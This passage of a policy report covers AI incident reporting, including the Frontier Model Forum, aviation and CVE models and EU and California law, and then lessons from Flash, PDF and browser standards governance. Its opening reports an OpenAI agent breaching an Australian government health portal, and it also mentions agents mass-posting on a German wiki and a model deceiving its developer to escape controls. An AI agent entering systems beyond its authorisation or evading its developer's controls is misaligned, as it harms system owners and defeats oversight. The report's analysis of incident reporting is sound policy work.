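Self-disclosure still helped Australia, whose own agencies had failed to notice the breach. But the government then depended on OpenAI to explain it. Officials weren't confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing almost two weeks after the email, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

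Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and called the impact "relatively minor" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). A definition of "incident" that required serious harm would therefore have excluded the first known case of an AI agent breaking into an Australian government system.

### Should developers share reports only with one another?

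The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading AI developers set up in 2023. Meserole (2026), its director, told a US congressional hearing that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all six signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members exchange under the agreement: weaknesses in models, such as ways around safety rules; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and worrying new capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* adds that the exchange covers risks from biological and chemical weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

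There are good reasons to keep such an exchange private. An engineer can describe a failure more frankly if the description won't appear in a lawsuit or a competitor's advertisement. A working method for making a model help with a biological weapon would also be dangerous to publish. If the method is shared privately, five competitors can test their models against it within hours, whereas a public notice might reach attackers before the repairs are ready.

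Competition law is another reason to limit what companies share. Competitors that discuss prices or launch dates can break antitrust law, and a warning about a new model's capabilities may reveal its maker's plans. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum's members had experts and lawyers spend about a year defining what they could exchange. But antitrust law doesn't justify every restriction. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

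Everyone outside the group loses out. A small developer may have the same weakness and never hear about it. The public can't tell whether members share their worst failures or only the convenient ones, because the agreement is voluntary and the exchanges are secret. A warning to Google or Anthropic about the Medicare breach would not have helped Services Australia secure its portal.

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't present this exchange as a substitute for official reports. Its brief on the subject (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and points to aviation and nuclear energy as models. In material on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum says incident reports normally go from industry to an authority within a set time.

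#### GIFCT's shared database

Social media companies have run a similar exchange for longer. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It runs a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the fingerprint, and the others can search for copies without exchanging the video itself. Each company decides for itself whether to remove a match.

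After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, members added fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. No company would have found them all as quickly alone.

GIFCT later became an independent nonprofit, with an advisory committee that includes governments and civil society, but company representatives still make up its board. GIFCT publishes transparency reports and has widened its criteria, which had relied heavily on a United Nations sanctions list and so covered Islamist groups better than far-right ones.

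Critics have mainly objected that outsiders can't check the database's entries. A fingerprint doesn't show what is in the video, so even a researcher with the whole database couldn't tell which entries were mistakes. If one company wrongly labels footage of a war crime as terrorist propaganda, other platforms may remove it too, and the person who filmed it may never learn why. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in 2020, because companies were coordinating decisions about speech without public accountability.

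The Frontier Model Forum's exchange carries less risk of wrongful removal because it concerns the members' own models. But as a public safeguard, it has the same weakness. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of the reports to see whether members act on them, without publishing anything an attacker could use.

### Would an aviation-style system work for AI?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a failure to share a warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

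The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. The FAA provides most of the money but doesn't see who filed a report.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers can report problems. NASA analysts read each report and may call the person who sent it for details. They remove names and other identifying facts before adding the report to a public database. If they see an urgent danger, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

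The FAA also won't penalize someone for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days and meet certain other conditions. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents such as crashes.

ASRS has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. But NASA can't order an airline to change anything, and it doesn't investigate most reports in depth. Because reporting is voluntary, 100 reports about one airport and 50 about another don't prove that the first is twice as dangerous.

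OpenAI's employees send their concerns to OpenAI, whereas an airline pilot can report to NASA through ASRS without asking the airline. An AI equivalent would let an engineer report a near miss to a public body that neither competes with the developer nor punishes it.

Two differences would make this harder in AI. First, a pilot mainly fears the regulator, which can promise leniency, but an AI engineer may be more afraid of losing a job or valuable shares, so protection against retaliation by employers would matter more than immunity from fines. Second, NASA can make a report anonymous because it describes one flight among millions. Removing the company's name from a report about thousands of agents posting on a German wiki would do little to hide which company it was, so some AI reports would have to stay confidential for longer or appear only in summaries.

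### Can companies number their own failures?

Software security offers a model for letting companies contribute to a shared record without fully controlling it. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list in which each known software flaw has its own number, so security teams can check whether two warnings concern the same flaw. MITRE, a US nonprofit, has run the list since 1999 with US government funding, and the list gained about 40,000 entries in 2024.

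Several hundred organisations besides MITRE can assign numbers, and many of them are software companies that number flaws in their own products. These companies know the code and can publish a repair at the same time as the entry. But they also have a reason to refuse a number, or to describe a serious flaw as an ordinary bug.

CVE limits this conflict with published rules and an appeals process. If a company refuses to assign a flaw a CVE number, whoever found it can appeal to a higher authority in the programme. They can also publish the evidence independently, which is easier when the flaw is in software that anyone can inspect than when the evidence is in an agent's private logs.

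Outsiders make mistakes too, and the maker of a product sometimes has the most accurate view of its faults. In 2023, someone obtained a vulnerability number for an old bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The US government's vulnerability database first rated the bug's severity 9.8 out of 10, then cut the score to 3.3 after curl's developers objected. The developers later became one of the authorities that assign these numbers.

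CVE's main weakness was its funding. Although its steward, MITRE, was an independent nonprofit, security teams around the world depended on a single US government contract. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended it for 11 months at the last moment. Members of CVE's board announced a new foundation to reduce the reliance on one government, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database.

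AI incident records could use a similar numbering system. News reports disagree about basic facts in OpenAI's cases. ABC News gave 18 July as the date of the Medicare breach, while the released documents say 19 June. Fried and Sabin dated OpenAI's earliest published example to October 2025, while Forlini's later article dated it to January. A shared number would let the AI Incident Database, the OECD and the developer link their records and correct them, though it wouldn't prove which account was right.

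### What must developers report by law?

The EU and California now require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. The requirements come from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it.

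| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls |
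| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, two to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| What the public sees | No automatic publication | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

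The EU code gives companies two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In California, companies must send urgent warnings to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state also gives the public a way to report incidents and protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

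These laws limit a developer's freedom to stay silent, but the developer is still the first to judge whether it must report an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company investigates each incident and assesses whether the law requires a report. The framework sets its threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An authority can punish a company that wrongly stays silent, but only if the authority learns of the incident some other way.

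Many near misses also fall outside the rules. Constantin points out that the wiki incident didn't clearly fit the EU code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. The Medicare breach caused no death or injury, so it probably fell outside most of California's definition. Some developers may report more than they must. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes an OpenAI report that the AI Act may not have required.

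Neither AI law requires the developer to warn the organisation whose system its model entered, although privacy and cybersecurity laws may. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law when the Medicare breach happened, and its government plans to introduce one in 2027.

The developer should give that first warning, because it may be the only one that knows. But it shouldn't have the final say over the public record. A public body without the power to punish could take confidential reports of near misses, as NASA does, while regulators receive reports of serious harm. An independent database could then publish numbered entries, with the developer's account beside the victim's. The database would need money from several governments or donors to avoid CVE's funding problem.

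Even a simple deadline would have brought an earlier warning in Australia. European privacy law gives companies 72 hours to tell regulators about most breaches of personal data. If OpenAI had faced the same limit for warning the owners of systems its agents entered, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived.

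## What does Flash show about a standard owned by one firm?

Most shared AI safety tools are only a few years old, so it is too early to know how ownership by one company will turn out over decades. Flash, a system for showing animation, games and video on websites, is an older case whose outcome is known.

Artists made animations in the Flash authoring program and saved them as SWF files. Browsers couldn't play these files themselves, so users installed Flash Player, a plug-in that played them in part of the page. In 1996 Macromedia, a US software company, bought the small firm that developed the technology. It gave the player away and charged for the authoring program. Adobe bought Macromedia in 2005.

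Browsers of that period had no common way to play video and often displayed the same page differently, but a Flash file looked the same in all of them. YouTube used Flash when it launched in 2005. According to Adobe (2008), Flash content could by then reach over 98% of internet-connected desktop computers, and more than 75% of broadcasters that streamed video on the web used it. *Sustainability of Digital Formats*, a guide from the US Library of Congress, cites surveys that found Flash content on more than 20% of websites.

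### What did Adobe control?

Adobe controlled Flash's file format, its only complete player and its main authoring program. Adobe also decided when to fix security flaws, because nobody else had the player's full source code. Browser makers could deliver Adobe's fixes faster, as Google did by including an updated player in Chrome, or they could block Flash.

Macromedia had published the SWF specification since 1998, but each version came out too late to help direct competitors. Robertson (2008) recalls in *Adobe opens door for creating alternative SWF players* that the company released each new authoring program and player together and published the matching specification a few months later, so competitors started work on new features when Macromedia was already selling them. Adobe had been one of those competitors, with a program called LiveMotion.

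The licence also barred anyone from using the specification to build a player. McIntosh (2005), in *Flash Support In Squeak*, quotes the clause as covering any "runtime, client, player, executable or other program that reads or renders .swf". Macromedia also ruled out video encoders and streaming services in its FAQ, reproduced in Donmez (2006), *Flash 8 (FLV) File Specificaton out*. Other companies could make more Flash files, which made Macromedia's player more useful, but they couldn't use the specification to replace that player.

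There was a respectable reason for the ban. In *The Open Web*, Ward (2008), who worked at Adobe and had lobbied against the ban, says the company wanted to avoid incompatible versions. If a half-finished player had shown a broken page, visitors might have blamed the website. But the ban also protected Macromedia, and later Adobe, from competition.

Programmers who wanted a free Flash player had to work out the format by studying the raw contents of files. *Rob Savoye discusses the Gnash project* (Cook, 2008) describes one such effort, Gnash. The licence for Adobe's own player barred users from developing a competing product, so Gnash let volunteers who had accepted it only test its software remotely and report bugs. Since nearly every desktop had Adobe's player, the clause kept many potential contributors away from the code. In February 2008, Gnash supported many features of Flash 7, a version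 from 2003, while Adobe was on version 9.

### Why didn't opening the format create a competitor?

On 1 May 2008, Adobe announced the Open Screen Project, a plan to put the same Flash software on phones, televisions and computers. Adobe lifted the restrictions on the SWF and Flash video specifications, so anyone could use them to build a player. It also promised to publish more technical interfaces and to stop charging device makers for the next major versions of the player. Intel, Nokia, Samsung and the BBC were among the supporters, but LinuxDevices noted that Apple, Google and Microsoft were missing.

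Adobe kept the player's source code and the Flash trademarks. It planned to share the interfaces for adapting its player to new devices only with project members, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Adobe and Nokia Provide $10 Million Fund for Mobile Flash Development*. Flash files could also contain audio and video in formats that other companies had patented, and Adobe could not give away the rights to those formats.

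Adobe also opened the Flash format after volunteers had already reverse-engineered it, according to programmers commenting on *Adobe's Open Screen Project* (2008), a news item on the Linux site LWN. One added that making a player behave correctly took much more trial and error. Websites depended on what Adobe's player actually did, including behaviour that a written specification might not cover.

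Computerworld New Zealand reported that Adobe didn't know whether anyone would build a rival player. No competitor matched Adobe's player while Flash was in wide use. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, started an open-source replacement called Shumway in 2012 and abandoned it in 2016.

Adobe also continued to decide how Flash developed. In May 2010, Adobe executive David Wadhwani conceded that the company generated virtually all the new features, although he said it considered other developers' feedback (Los Angeles Times, *Adobe fires back at Apple with letter on ‘open markets’*, 2010).

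### Why did Apple refuse Flash?

Apple never allowed the Flash plug-in on the iPhone or iPad. Its chief executive, Steve Jobs, defended this in an open letter, *Thoughts on Flash* (2010). He called Flash a closed system, complained about its security and said it was the main reason Macs crashed. Many Flash sites required people to hover a mouse pointer over menus, which they couldn't do on a touchscreen. Flash video also drained batteries, because most of it used an older format that phone chips couldn't decode in hardware. Jobs said an iPhone could play video for up to ten hours with hardware decoding but less than five without it.

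Jobs gave the most weight to a different objection, that developers who built apps with Adobe's tools could use a new iPhone feature only after Adobe had added support for it. He had some evidence for this worry, because Adobe had taken almost ten years to adopt Apple's Mac OS X fully.

Apple also had a commercial interest. Free Flash games on the web would have competed with games in its App Store, where Apple took a 30% commission on paid apps. Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, called the technical complaints a "smoke screen" for Apple's wish to control software development, according to CRN's *Flashback*. He also blamed Apple's operating system for the crashes, according to Engadget's *Adobe CEO reponds to Steve's Flash rant* (2010).

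Narayen's charge fits Apple's April 2010 ban on iPhone apps converted from Flash better than it fits Apple's exclusion of the Flash browser plug-in. The converted apps didn't need the plug-in, so its faults couldn't justify the ban. Jobs argued that conversion tools produced worse apps, but such tools also made it cheaper to offer the same app on competing phones. Apple dropped the ban in September, after press reports that US antitrust agencies were considering an investigation.

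The case against the plug-in itself held up better. Jobs wrote that Adobe had repeatedly postponed a smartphone version and had never shown Apple one that performed well. Scott Forstall, who had led Apple's iPhone software, later testified that Apple had tried to help Adobe and that the results were "abysmal and embarrassing". Forstall was not a neutral witness, but reviewers also found Flash unreliable on Android phones. Adobe stopped developing the mobile browser plug-in in November 2011.

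Two weeks after Jobs's letter, Adobe's founders, Chuck Geschke and John Warnock, replied that no single company should control the web. Their letter, reproduced in MacStories' *Adobe Founders Respond to Apple*, compared Flash with PostScript, Adobe's language for describing printed pages. PostScript had attracted 72 clone makers, and Adobe said it had stayed ahead by making better products. The comparison was too generous to Flash, because Macromedia and Adobe had barred competing Flash players while Flash was becoming dominant.

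### How did security problems end Flash?

A Flash file could contain a program, which the Flash player ran on a website visitor's computer. An attacker who found a flaw in the player could hide an attack in an advertisement on an ordinary website. Because the same player ran almost everywhere, one flaw could expose a large share of the world's computers until Adobe released a fix and people installed it.

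Apple and Adobe drew opposite conclusions from the security firm Symantec's findings for 2009. Jobs said Symantec had singled out Flash for one of the worst records, while Adobe said Flash had the second-fewest vulnerabilities of the technologies listed. MacSurfer's *How secure is Flash?* includes a response from technology journalist Ed Bott, who called Adobe's statement "a gross distortion of the facts". A count of flaws is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out how serious they are and how often attackers use them.

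Later evidence was worse for Adobe on both measures. More than 300 flaws in Flash Player entered the CVE list in 2015. Recorded Future, a security company, found that eight of the ten vulnerabilities that ready-made attack kits used most that year were in Flash. In July 2015, a leak from the surveillance company Hacking Team exposed more flaws. Mozilla responded by blocking Flash by default in Firefox, and Facebook's security chief asked Adobe to set an end date, according to The Conversation.

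By then, websites could replace most Flash content with HTML5, a version of the web's own page language that supported video. Google said the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash each day fell from 80% in 2014 to 17% in 2017. In July 2017, Adobe announced that it would end support on 31 December 2020, which gave website owners almost three and a half years to move. From 12 January 2021, Adobe also blocked Flash content from running in the player (Adobe, 2021).

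#### What happened to old Flash content?

Some organisations still weren't ready. South Africa's tax agency released its own browser in January 2021 so that people could fill in its remaining Flash forms. Adobe let another company, Harman, support paying business customers, while a separate version continued in China.

Volunteers saved many of the games and animations. Flashpoint, a free archive, had collected more than 160,000 works by October 2023. The Internet Archive plays old Flash files with Ruffle, an open-source program that imitates Adobe's player. Ruffle's developers could use the specification that Adobe had opened in 2008 through the Open Screen Project, so the project helped with preservation, although it came too late to create a strong competitor.

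### Why did PDF last longer?

Adobe also created the PDF document format and published its specification in 1993. In 2008, the same year it opened Flash, it handed PDF to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a body whose members are national standards organisations. ISO published the format as a standard that July, and its committees took over decisions about later versions.

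| | PDF | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Competing readers or players | Allowed from 1993 | Barred from using the specification until May 2008 |
| Independent software by 2008 | Several widely used readers, including Apple's Preview | Incomplete volunteer projects |
| Patents | Adobe licensed its essential patents free of charge | Some audio and video formats depended on other companies' patents |
| Adobe's main income from it | Acrobat, its program for creating and editing PDFs | The authoring program, plus device fees until the Open Screen Project |
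| Who decided new versions after 2008 | ISO committees | Adobe |

Timing and independent software probably mattered more to PDF than the transfer to ISO. By 2008, people could already open a PDF without Adobe's program, so ISO took over a format that several organisations knew how to implement. The first ISO version still referred to some technology that only Adobe defined. ISO removed that dependence in its next major version, which it didn't publish until 2017. Committees can be slow, and a nine-year wait would have hurt Flash more than PDF because Flash competed on new features.

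Adobe's income explains less than it might seem to, because Adobe gave away both the PDF reader and the desktop Flash player and sold the software for making files. Geschke told The Wall Street Journal in 2010 that Adobe's success didn't depend on Flash. Adobe later renamed its Flash authoring program Animate and added HTML5 output, so it could keep selling the program without maintaining Flash.

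PDF had serious security problems too, and attackers often targeted Adobe Reader. But users could switch to another reader and keep their documents. Mozilla put its own PDF viewer into Firefox in 2013, while its similar project for Flash failed. Flash was harder to copy, though, and HTML5 gave developers a reason to leave it. PDF had no such successor, so the comparison doesn't prove that an ISO transfer would have saved Flash.

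### Which lessons apply to AI safety tools?

A published specification gives users little protection if only one organisation has working software. A practical check for a safety test is whether a second team can run it from the published materials and get the same scores. For a provenance standard, the check is whether two independently written programs produce the same results on the same files. Stewards should invite these checks before everyone depends on the original, and should publish changes before using them in their own products.

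Macromedia's worry about incompatible versions also applies to AI. If ten developers each modify a safety test, their scores may no longer be comparable. Instead of banning other versions, the steward can let anyone change the software but reserve the test's name for versions that reproduce an agreed set of results. Robertson suggested that Adobe might certify alternative players in a similar way.

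A watermark could be harder for others to take over than Flash was. Ruffle's developers could study old files and the published format, but nobody can rebuild a watermark detector that depends on a secret key if the key is lost. Google could guard against this by depositing SynthID's detector and any keys with a trusted organisation that may use them only if the service closes.

C2PA is less exposed to this problem. An Adobe designer co-chairs its user-experience task force, according to Adobe's *Behind the design*, but C2PA records would stay readable without Adobe.

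Flash is a poor guide to biased measurement because it was a product platform, and Adobe didn't use it to score competitors. Its main failures concerned security, openness and succession. Users could also see a crash or a drained battery, whereas a biased safety test can produce believable scores for years. Most AI developers would also lack Apple's power to refuse a standard. Apple could leave Flash off its phones and still sell millions of them, but a start-up may have to use a particular test if its customers or regulators expect the results.

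## What do browser standards show about control shared by competitors?

Flash had one owner, but companies that make competing browsers share control of HTML, the web's page language. Two organisations have written it.

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994. By 2017 it had more than 400 members, including browser makers, film companies, universities and charities. Members review the plan for each new standard, a working group drafts the standard, and members review the draft. W3C tries to resolve formal objections by consensus. When that failed, Berners-Lee used to decide as Director, but a council took over that role in 2023. Browser makers don't have to follow the finished standards, which W3C calls Recommendations.

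People at Apple, Mozilla and Opera started the other organisation, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), in 2004. They thought W3C was too slow, and they disliked its plan to move the web to XHTML, a stricter language. Anyone can suggest a change to a WHATWG standard, but a steering group settles serious disputes. WHATWG's founding agreement names Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla as the members of that group, and all four must agree before another company can join.

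### How did HTML move to the browser makers?

W3C joined WHATWG's work on HTML in 2006 and closed its own XHTML 2 group in 2009, according to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019). In 2012 the two organisations began editing separate versions of HTML, so a programmer could find two official descriptions of the same feature.

WHATWG's version gained strength in 2017, when all four companies agreed on a patent policy and a way to govern the group. In *Further working mode changes*, WHATWG admitted that it had only partly met its goals without all the makers of browser engines, the software that turns a page's code into what people see.

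The conflict came to a head in April 2018, when W3C planned to approve its own version 4.1 of the DOM, the interface that lets a program read and change a web page. All four browser makers objected, and the standard went no further, even though W3C had hundreds of other members (Cimpanu, 2019, *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*).

In May 2019 W3C and WHATWG agreed that WHATWG would maintain the only current version of HTML and the DOM. W3C stopped publishing its own versions, but it can review WHATWG's periodic snapshots and endorse them as Recommendations. Disputes go to WHATWG's steering group, W3C's technical reviewers and W3C's Director. If the two organizations still disagree and someone publishes a fork, either can end the agreement, according to W3C's summary of the terms. In 2021 they extended the arrangement to more standards (W3C, 2021).

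W3C gave up control because a web standard has little effect until browsers follow it. W3C's members could approve any text, but programmers wrote pages to work in the browsers people used.

The steering group's members have equal votes but very unequal numbers of users. The shares below come from Expanded Ramblings (2026).

| Company | Browser | Engine | Share of worldwide use, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
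| Google | Chrome | Blink | 69.0% |
| Apple | Safari | WebKit | 16.4% |
| Microsoft | Edge | Blink | 5.5% |
| Mozilla | Firefox | Gecko | 2.3% |

Suppose a website has a million visits a month, and a new feature would earn it one cent per visit in browsers that support it. Building and maintaining the feature costs $5,000 a month. If only Chrome supports it, the site earns about $6,900 and makes a profit. If only Safari and Firefox support it, the site earns about $1,870 and loses money. Google alone can therefore make a feature worth using, while Apple and Mozilla can't, even together.

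The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) describes how Chrome frequently added features that became standards in practice before any standards body had adopted them. Google replied that other browsers did this too.

Microsoft's seat adds less independence than it seems, because Edge is built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Microsoft can change its copy of the code, but a company that forks Chromium has to maintain its own version and loses Google's later improvements. Companies told the CMA that this made rejecting Google's changes costly.

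### Encrypted Media Extensions

In 2013 W3C took on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for browsers to play encrypted films. When someone starts a film on Netflix, the browser uses EME to communicate with a decryption module, which is separate and usually secret software that unlocks the video. Film companies use such digital rights management (DRM) to prevent copying. Websites had previously needed plug-ins for DRM.

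US law generally bans people from getting around DRM, even if they don't copy anything illegally. A security researcher who took a decryption module apart to look for flaws could therefore face a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights charity and W3C member, offered to stop opposing EME if W3C members promised not to use these laws against anyone unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. EFF said the promise would leave companies' other legal rights intact.

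W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) lists seven objections to the standard. Critics said that it:

- didn't protect users well enough
- was hard to support in free software
- left the decryption modules undefined
- lacked the promise EFF wanted
- could make it harder to adapt videos for disabled people
- disadvantaged new browser makers
- could prevent libraries from archiving films.

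Berners-Lee approved EME in July 2017. He ruled that W3C had dealt with some of the objections and overruled the rest. He supported the idea of protecting researchers, but W3C had tried several times to get its members to agree on a promise to do so and failed. He concluded that a minority shouldn't be able to block work that W3C had already authorised.

EFF appealed and argued that W3C had never put the promise to its members (EFF, 2017), while W3C wrote in a post that the overwhelming majority of participants rejected it. Both accounts may be accurate if W3C sought members' views informally without asking all of them for a formal decision.

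The appeal led to a member vote, in which 108 supported EME, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained (W3C, 2017). Supporters made up 65% of those who took a side, but 58% when abstentions are included. EME would have failed under C2PA's 75% rule. W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

#### Was W3C right?

W3C had a reasonable case for EME itself. People were already watching encrypted films online, and plug-ins protected them less than EME does. The standard bars decryption modules from making their own network connections outside the browser and requires them to let users clear stored data. W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, said in *Reflections on the EME debate* that critics had improved the standard's security, privacy and accessibility.

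W3C's refusal to require legal protection for researchers is harder to defend. W3C acknowledged that the standard couldn't fully enforce its protections while the modules were closed, so users depended on outsiders to find violations. Yet it only invited companies to follow voluntary guidelines. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) pointed out that W3C already required similar promises about patents. It could have made legal protection for researchers a condition of taking part too.

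But W3C probably had little power to insist. Google, Microsoft and Apple had already helped develop EME, and major browsers supported it before the vote. If W3C had refused to approve it, they could have kept using it anyway. The browser makers had no commercial reason to block one another, because they all wanted their customers to be able to watch films.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

A cookie is a small piece of information that a website stores in a visitor's browser. If an advertising company has ads on both a news site and a shoe shop's site, it can use a third-party cookie to recognise a person who visits both. Apple and Mozilla had already restricted these cookies when Google announced in January 2020 that it would remove them from Chrome. It planned to replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox.

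Google had a conflict of interest because it both makes Chrome and sells advertising. Competing ad companies relied on third-party cookies, while Google could still learn about people from its own services without them. Blocking those cookies in Chrome could therefore improve privacy and help Google beat its competitors.

The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021. It worried that Google would still be able to track people when its competitors no longer could. It also thought Google could move important advertising functions into Chrome, where outsiders couldn't check whether Google favoured its own business. Its third concern was that users would have too little choice over how companies used their data.

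In February 2022, Google made legally binding commitments for six years:

- It would consult other companies and publish the results of its tests.
- It would not design the tools to favour its own advertising business, or give that business useful information from Chrome that competitors lacked.
- It would accept a monitoring trustee approved by the CMA.
- It would wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could intervene if it still had concerns.

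The CMA closed its investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law.

#### Could other browser makers stop Google?

One of the new tools, Topics, showed how little power other browser makers had over Chrome. Chrome would sort the websites a person visited into about 350 subjects and pick the person's top five each week. An advertising company could receive up to three of these subjects, one from each of the past three weeks.

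W3C's technical reviewers rejected Topics in January 2023. Replying to Google on their behalf, Guy (2023) wrote that users had no fine control over what Chrome revealed or to whom, and added, "we do not want to see it proceed further". Apple's WebKit team and Mozilla also opposed it. Google's Kleber (2023) conceded that Topics was unlikely to win support from other browsers in its current form, but Google continued testing it. Google's *Intent to Ship* notice, which announced the planned release of Topics in Chrome, listed the other two engines' positions as "Negative".

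Apple and Mozilla could keep Topics out of their own browsers, but they couldn't protect people who used Chrome. The CMA had more power because it could continue its investigation and impose temporary measures if Google tried to remove the cookies before resolving the CMA's concerns.

#### How did the plan and the commitments end?

In July 2024, Google said it would keep third-party cookies and ask users whether to restrict them. In April 2025, it dropped the plan to ask. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced on 17 October 2025 that Google would retire Topics and most of the other tools, partly because few companies had adopted them. Topics was used on 13% of page loads, according to Google's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* notice.

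The CMA released Google from its commitments the same day, more than two years early. All 15 respondents to its consultation had objected, and some warned that Google could change its mind again. The CMA (2025) replied that its concerns had depended on Google's plan to remove the cookies, and that it could investigate again if Google revived the plan.

The commitments gave competitors information and a chance to object while Google was developing the tools. It's less clear whether the commitments caused Google's retreat, because the tools also performed poorly. The CMA's review of the tests found that publishers would earn materially less with them than with cookies.

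The outcome was good for competing ad companies but not for privacy. Chrome users kept the cookies that Apple and Mozilla had restricted. AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month* reports that the UK's privacy regulator was unhappy with Google's retreat. Browser engineer Alex Russell also called the retreat unhelpful on his blog Infrequently Noted (2024), although he thought good replacements should come first. A competition regulator can stop a dominant company from harming its competitors, but it may not get users the product they would prefer.

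### How do browser makers police certificates?

Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep a list of the certificate authorities they trust to vouch for websites, and a browser shows a warning if a site's certificate comes from any other issuer. Any trusted authority can usually issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority can put every site at risk.

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2017, Google's engineers accused it of improperly issuing at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec said the number was 127. Google and Mozilla decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. DigiCert later said it had helped thousands of customers through the change in 2018 (DigiCert's *The Entrust Distrust*).

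In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google's policy is to keep an authority on the list only if its value to users outweighs the risk, and Google concluded that Entrust's no longer did.

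Google limited the disruption. Chrome continued to accept certificates that Entrust had issued before 12 November, so websites could switch to another authority as their old certificates expired. Companies could also choose to trust Entrust on their own networks.

Google had a conflict of interest here too, because it runs its own certificate authority, which could gain customers from Entrust. But there are good reasons to think it acted for security. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024), published a few hours before Google's announcement, described Entrust's problems with the lists of Mozilla and other browser makers going back to 2020. Apple and Mozilla later stopped trusting new Entrust certificates as well. Outsiders could also read the incident reports on which Google based its decision.

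Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) called Google's decision disappointing but said Entrust understood what had led to it. Even if no attacker had exploited the errors, an authority that repeatedly breaks the rules and doesn't fix its procedures is more likely to make a dangerous mistake later. Removing Entrust was therefore a precaution that improved security, although nobody has measured by how much.

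The decision also showed how much power the lists give browser makers. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in early 2025. A wrongful removal could do the same damage to an honest company, so it matters that several browser makers keep separate lists. If only Google had removed Entrust, customers and regulators would have had more reason to suspect its motives. C2PA has only one official list, so a camera maker left off it can't point to a different decision elsewhere.

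### When do competitors keep one another in check?

Competing browser makers agree on how most features should behave, so programmers can write one page for several browsers. Each company has a strong reason to follow the shared standards, since users may leave a browser if websites don't work in it.

Because browser tests are public, a company can't easily hide that its browser fails the tests for a feature it claims to support. The browser makers contribute to a shared collection called web-platform-tests, and a public website shows which tests each browser passes. At a meeting in November 2025, a W3C group used these results to review features such as the one that lets a web page share a link through a phone's apps (W3C's *WebAppsWG TPAC 2025 Meeting* (2025)).

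The patent rules also protect newcomers. Companies that help write a standard generally agree to license, free of charge, any of their patents needed to implement it, so a small company can build a browser without first negotiating with every contributor. Contributors have a limited time to exclude a particular patent, and WHATWG publishes its snapshots partly to give them a chance to do so.

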